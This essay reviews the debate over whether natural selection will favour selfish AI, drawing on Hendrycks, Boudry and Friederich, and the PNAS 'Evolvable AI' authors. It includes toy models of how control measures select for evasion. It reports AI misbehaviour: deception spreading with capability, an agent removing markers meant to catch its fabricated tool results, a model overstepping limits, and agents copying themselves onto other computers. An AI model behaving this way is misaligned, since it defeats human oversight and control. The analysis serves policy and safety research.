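*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection may come to dominate AI development, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. The paper concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, in the sense of having no motivation to cooperate with people, even if nobody designs them that way.

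He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which apply to any selection loop: variation, inheritance and differential success. In the AI market, inheritance can happen when a company copies a rival's more capable design.

It is easy to accept that these conditions hold, but they also hold for bicycles and recipes, so they can't show by themselves that anything dangerous will happen. The argument depends mostly on the claim about selfishness.

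Hendrycks gives the example of companies that set different rules for their AI agents. One agent must never break the law, while another only has to avoid getting caught breaking it. The second agent should generally outperform the first because it can also break the law when doing so is profitable and unlikely to be detected. Deceiving people and seeking power can give agents an advantage in the same way. Even if some developers build well-behaved agents, others can build less scrupulous ones that outcompete them.

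This assumes that customers don't care about the rule itself. A bank that is liable for its agent's crimes may pay more for an agent that won't commit any. The argument also depends on the number of generations. Suppose the looser rule lets an agent's descendants multiply 1% faster per generation. After ten generations they outnumber the stricter agent's descendants by only about 10%, but after 1,000 they do so by about 21,000 to one. If a generation is a yearly product release, people have plenty of time to respond. But Hendrycks thinks that many generations could pass in a few minutes once AI systems develop their own successors. He also expects people to hand over more and more of their decisions, because a company whose agents have gone months without needing correction will check them less to save money, and its rivals will have to keep up. His argument is much stronger for that future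 than for the present.

His remedies are to design the agents' motivations carefully, to constrain their actions, and to build institutions that encourage cooperation. By his own reasoning, well-motivated and constrained agents lose to less constrained ones, so safety would depend mostly on the institutions making bad behaviour unprofitable.

### The comparison with domestication

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but regard these as a bare minimum. They use Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, which treats evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the most clearly Darwinian cases, offspring inherit from a few parents and differ from them in small ways. AI developers, by contrast, borrow ideas from unrelated systems and sometimes replace a whole design at once, so lines of descent mix and natural selection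 has less influence.

Boudry and Friederich consider the most important dimension to be how far intelligent agents direct the process. They compare AI development to domestication, in which breeders choose animals for traits that people want, such as docility. Breeders can compete ruthlessly without producing ruthless animals, because the breeder with the calmest dogs wins if customers want calm dogs.

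Boudry and Friederich extend this to markets and draw on the history of aviation and nuclear energy, two other risky technologies. The comparison with aviation is reassuring about faults that customers can see, because people hear about plane crashes and can avoid the airline. It is not reassuring about successful deception, because customers who don't notice it have no reason to choose another product.

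Their main dimension also combines distance from blind evolution with human control. An AI system that redesigned itself with great foresight would be even further from blind evolution than today's systems, but people would not be directing it. An article published by Human Progress avoids this problem by defining an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated under this definition, since most of them choose their own mates. According to the article, AI systems are still domesticated by this standard.

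Boudry and Friederich also set aside instrumental convergence, a separate argument for expecting dangerous AI. It holds that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to preserve itself and gain resources, whether or not the system evolved. So even if they are right about natural selection, they have answered only one reason to worry about selfish AI.

### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, a paper by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry), was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on 20 April 2026. It examines what happens when an AI system's components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve, and distinguishes two scenarios. In a *breeder scenario*, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In an *ecosystem scenario*, selection arises from an open environment, and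 whatever copies itself best spreads.

The breeding methods in the earlier sections belong to the breeder scenario. So does AutoML-Zero, which evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations until they rediscovered core ideas of machine learning, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*.

The standard example of an ecosystem is Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. Its programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time, and nobody scored them. Some evolved into parasites, which lacked the code for copying and used their neighbours' instead. Hosts then evolved resistance, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Cooperative programs also appeared, followed by cheats that took advantage of them. Selfish behaviour can evidently evolve in very simple programs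 that have no intelligence, even when nobody wants it to.

According to the same account, Müller and colleagues consider catastrophe less likely in the breeder scenario, but they still think breeding AI systems is riskier than breeding animals.

### Selecting for intelligence instead of tameness or yield

According to the PNAS paper, breeders have selected plants and animals for traits that do not affect people's ability to control how those organisms reproduce. For example, a cow that gives more milk is no better at escaping from the farm. Developers, however, select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or evade their control. The NESS (2026), a blog, notes that breeding could also make AI systems more predictable, but that people have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves.

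According to the Price equation, if people select only for capability, the change in controllability depends on its covariance with capability. If the correlation between the two were −0.3, more capable systems would tend to be slightly harder to control. Assuming that copying is exact and the relationship is linear, controllability would then fall by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation gained in capability.

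A breeder who can measure controllability can stop this loss by selecting on a combined score:

$$F=\text{capability}+0.3\times\text{controllability}$$

This score has zero covariance with controllability, so average controllability stays level. Capability still rises 95% as fast as before at the same selection pressure. In general, for a correlation of $r$, the breeder gives controllability a weight of $-r$ and keeps a fraction $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ of the progress in capability. At a correlation of −0.9, that fraction is only 44%, and a careful developer would fall behind competitors who ignored controllability. Hendrycks's worry about competition is therefore serious if the correlation is strong and fairly easy to deal with if it is weak, but neither side has estimated the correlation.

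In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that greater capability doesn't bring a drive for dominance. Chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This is a fair answer to the claim that intelligence alone makes a system want to escape, but a chess program can only choose moves. An agent selected for planning, breaking into computers or persuading people is gaining the skills it would need to evade control. GPT-6.1 Astra's persistence and its overstepping of limits may be two linked traits.

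Müller and colleagues also warn that a system doesn't need superior intelligence to be dangerous. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. *Robot Evolution* makes a similar point about evolving physical robots, which might do serious harm with the intelligence of an animal. These examples suggest that people control livestock mainly because they decide which animals reproduce, which they don't do with rabies viruses, and not because they are cleverer.

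*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026) added that breeders of complex AI systems can judge them only by outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. The same weakness let Ofria's digital organisms pass a brief test by misbehaving only occasionally. A breeder can include controllability in the score, but only to the extent that it shows up in tests.

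### Who decides which systems do well

In most of the experiments in the earlier sections, the researchers chose the fitness function, but a commercial AI system has no single breeder. Its developer runs safety tests and benchmarks, customers choose between products, and other companies build on the ones they like. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues argue that selection by others can undo a developer's careful selection. A developer may favour docile models, but platforms may then select for engagement, criminals for offensive ability, and the market for an early release.

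Suppose a developer selects once, using tests to raise the share of cautious variants from 50% to 80%, and then releases the variants openly. If users keep selecting by copying reckless variants three times as often as cautious ones, the cautious share drops to 57% after one round of copying and to 13% after three.

For this to happen, users' copies have to become the parents of later copies. That is possible with openly released models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. With a closed model, customers choose between products, but the company decides what to build next, so customers' preferences affect the next generation only through the company's decisions. The company can reject a popular trait that it considers dangerous.

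Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people produced medieval crop varieties and dog breeds, often without a conscious plan, and he argues that this was not blind evolution. He also expects breeders with different aims to select for different traits, which would make it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish.

The point that different breeders select in different directions applies only to traits on which they disagree. Some dog breeders wanted hunters and others wanted herders or lapdogs, but nearly all of them wanted dogs that people could live with. If nearly all users of AI agents prefer the ones that finish the job, traits that help with this will spread in every lineage, and some of those traits may be undesirable.

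Boudry also accepts that people may breed AI systems for addictive or offensive purposes. He compares this to tobacco companies designing cigarettes, where the harm comes from human intentions and not from blind evolution. Such systems would still count as domesticated, as does a guard dog bred to attack. But this makes domestication less reassuring, because whether the selection was blind makes little difference to the people harmed.

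The two sides also interpret deception in current models differently. Boudry thinks it mostly comes from training on human writing, because a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will continue the story. He also argues that deception lowers a model's fitness, since companies retrain models that show it. Müller and colleagues answer that deception gives a system leverage over people wherever it came from. Later selection can act on any heritable difference, regardless of its origin. Boudry is probably right that companies select against the deception they notice, but the deception they miss remains. Harris's theorem showed that deception can spread alongside capability when it earns a program resources.

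### The comparison with antibiotic resistance

Müller and colleagues expect imperfect control of evolving AI to select most strongly for whatever evades it, just as an antibiotic that kills almost all of the bacteria leaves the resistant ones with little competition. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, therefore calls for central human control of AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete".

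In a simple example, one AI system in a million can evade a control measure that removes 99% of the others. The survivors then multiply until the population returns to its original size. Each round of removal and regrowth multiplies the ratio of evaders to ordinary systems by 100, so evaders make up half the population after three rounds and 99% after four. A weaker measure that removed only half of the ordinary systems would need about 20 rounds to bring the evaders to half. Stronger control therefore selects for evasion faster, as long as some systems can still evade it and the population keeps recovering.

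But the population doesn't always recover. Suppose 1,000 systems each make three copies per generation before shutting down, and people catch 80% of the copies. Each system then leaves 0.6 successors on average, so the population shrinks and dies out after making about 7,500 copies. If one copy in a million is an evader, the chance that one appears before the population dies out is under 1%. To make the population shrink in this example, people have to catch more than two thirds of the copies, not all of them. Similarly, Boudry mentions smallpox as the one human infectious disease that people have eradicated, and eradicating it didn't require vaccinating everyone.

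The demand for perfect control is therefore too strong as a general rule. It makes more sense if evaders are common. If one in 1,000 copies were an evader, at least one would almost certainly appear among the 7,500. AI systems might reach such a rate because they don't have to wait for lucky mutations. The Brighter Side of News reports the PNAS paper's argument that AI systems could pass on what they have learned, borrow code from public libraries, and work out which change would help them replicate. Rates measured in bacteria would then be a poor guide to how often evaders appear among AI systems.

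The example also shows the value of acting early, because a population of 1,000 has far fewer chances to produce an evader than a population of a billion.

### Controlling reproduction after an open release

The PNAS paper's proposals include human approval before an AI system deploys or hosts itself, and records of where modified versions came from. The Brighter Side of News also lists routine deception tests, licences, staged releases and audits.

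A company can do most of this for a model that runs only on its own servers. After releasing a model openly, the company can't recall the copies or make their owners report what they do with them. If "absolute and complete" control means a central authority approves every copy and modification, it is not feasible for models that people have already downloaded. Governments could restrict future releases or require the owners of large data centres to check what they run, but small models can run without one.

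A narrower, more realistic aim is to ensure that people decide when a model is copied. Somebody who downloads and copies a model still makes that decision. The danger that both sides describe begins when systems make and spread copies without a human decision. Boudry agrees that agents able to do this should probably be banned outright, so the two sides disagree less about policy than about theory.

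Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems without measurable criteria. They propose checking an AI system, including the software around the model, for five properties:

- It can create new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools, code or other parts persist and pass to later versions.
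- It can produce variation, for instance by rewriting or fine-tuning itself.
- Something selects among the versions, such as a benchmark, the market or success at evading controls.
- It has access to an environment, such as a web browser, cloud computers or robots.

The list helps identify an evolutionary loop, but not who controls it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrites itself, has most or all of these properties inside its isolated environment, yet its researchers chose the benchmarks and could stop the run. Rana and Singh's proposed limits on release address control more directly by forbidding agents to acquire cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision, and by requiring tests that an agent can be shut down. Rana and Singh also want developers to record each system's ancestry, so that if one version has a fault, its developer can find relatives that might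 share it. These records would not include open models that someone modified in secret.

### Evidence from existing systems

Boudry points to the Darwin Gödel Machine as evidence that AI is still domesticated, because its agents reproduce based on how well they do on coding tests that people selected. Müller and colleagues see the same system as a step towards an ecosystem, since it also improves its own ability to write code. Both descriptions are accurate. People controlled the main search through the benchmarks, but one agent removed the markers meant to detect when it made up tool results, which shows that choosing the test is not enough to get the behaviour they wanted.

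As evidence that domestication works, Boudry cites Will Rinehart's claim that newer models score better on alignment tests and that competition has encouraged companies to build better alignment tools. The scores are relevant, but selection can weaken this kind of test. OpenAI's decisions in 2026 only partly fit Boudry's account, since the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra but released GPT-6.2 Astra even though its reports were less complete.

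The evidence on self-replication seems to have changed quickly. The April paper said that known agents were not capable of full self-replication, according to The Brighter Side of News. In their July reply, Müller and colleagues cite Pan and colleagues (2025) on AI systems that replicated themselves without explicit instruction, and Air and colleagues (2026) on models that broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability. Copying alone also isn't evolution, and Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases because they reproduce without mutating. An ecosystem scenario would also need heritable differences between copies, and enough time outside human control for those differences to matter. But self-copying was the requirement that AI systems most clearly lacked, so these experiments weaken Boudry's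 claim that the danger is still distant.

Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. The principle supports steps with small downsides, such as a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. It is less helpful in deciding whether to restrict open models, because doing so would have large downsides. They add that their intuition agrees with Hendrycks's, but they draw on his paper, so the agreement is not fully independent evidence.

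Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably escape and reproduce on their own eventually, either by accident or because somebody releases them deliberately. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. A reader commented on his essay that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into them, so escaped AI systems might stay fairly docile. That docility could help for a while, but it would fade if the systems evolved through thousands of generations in which docile ones were easier to catch.

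Computer viruses are an imperfect guide, since people write them and most do not evolve. Boudry's other reason for optimism is that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. Whether the same is true of escaped AI systems depends on how much they need people. At present they need people to supply electricity and repair computers, which would limit how much they could harm people without harming themselves. If AI systems could maintain their own hardware, they would resemble competitors more than parasites. The PNAS paper's example for that case is cyanobacteria, which filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the Earth uninhabitable for the organisms already living there.
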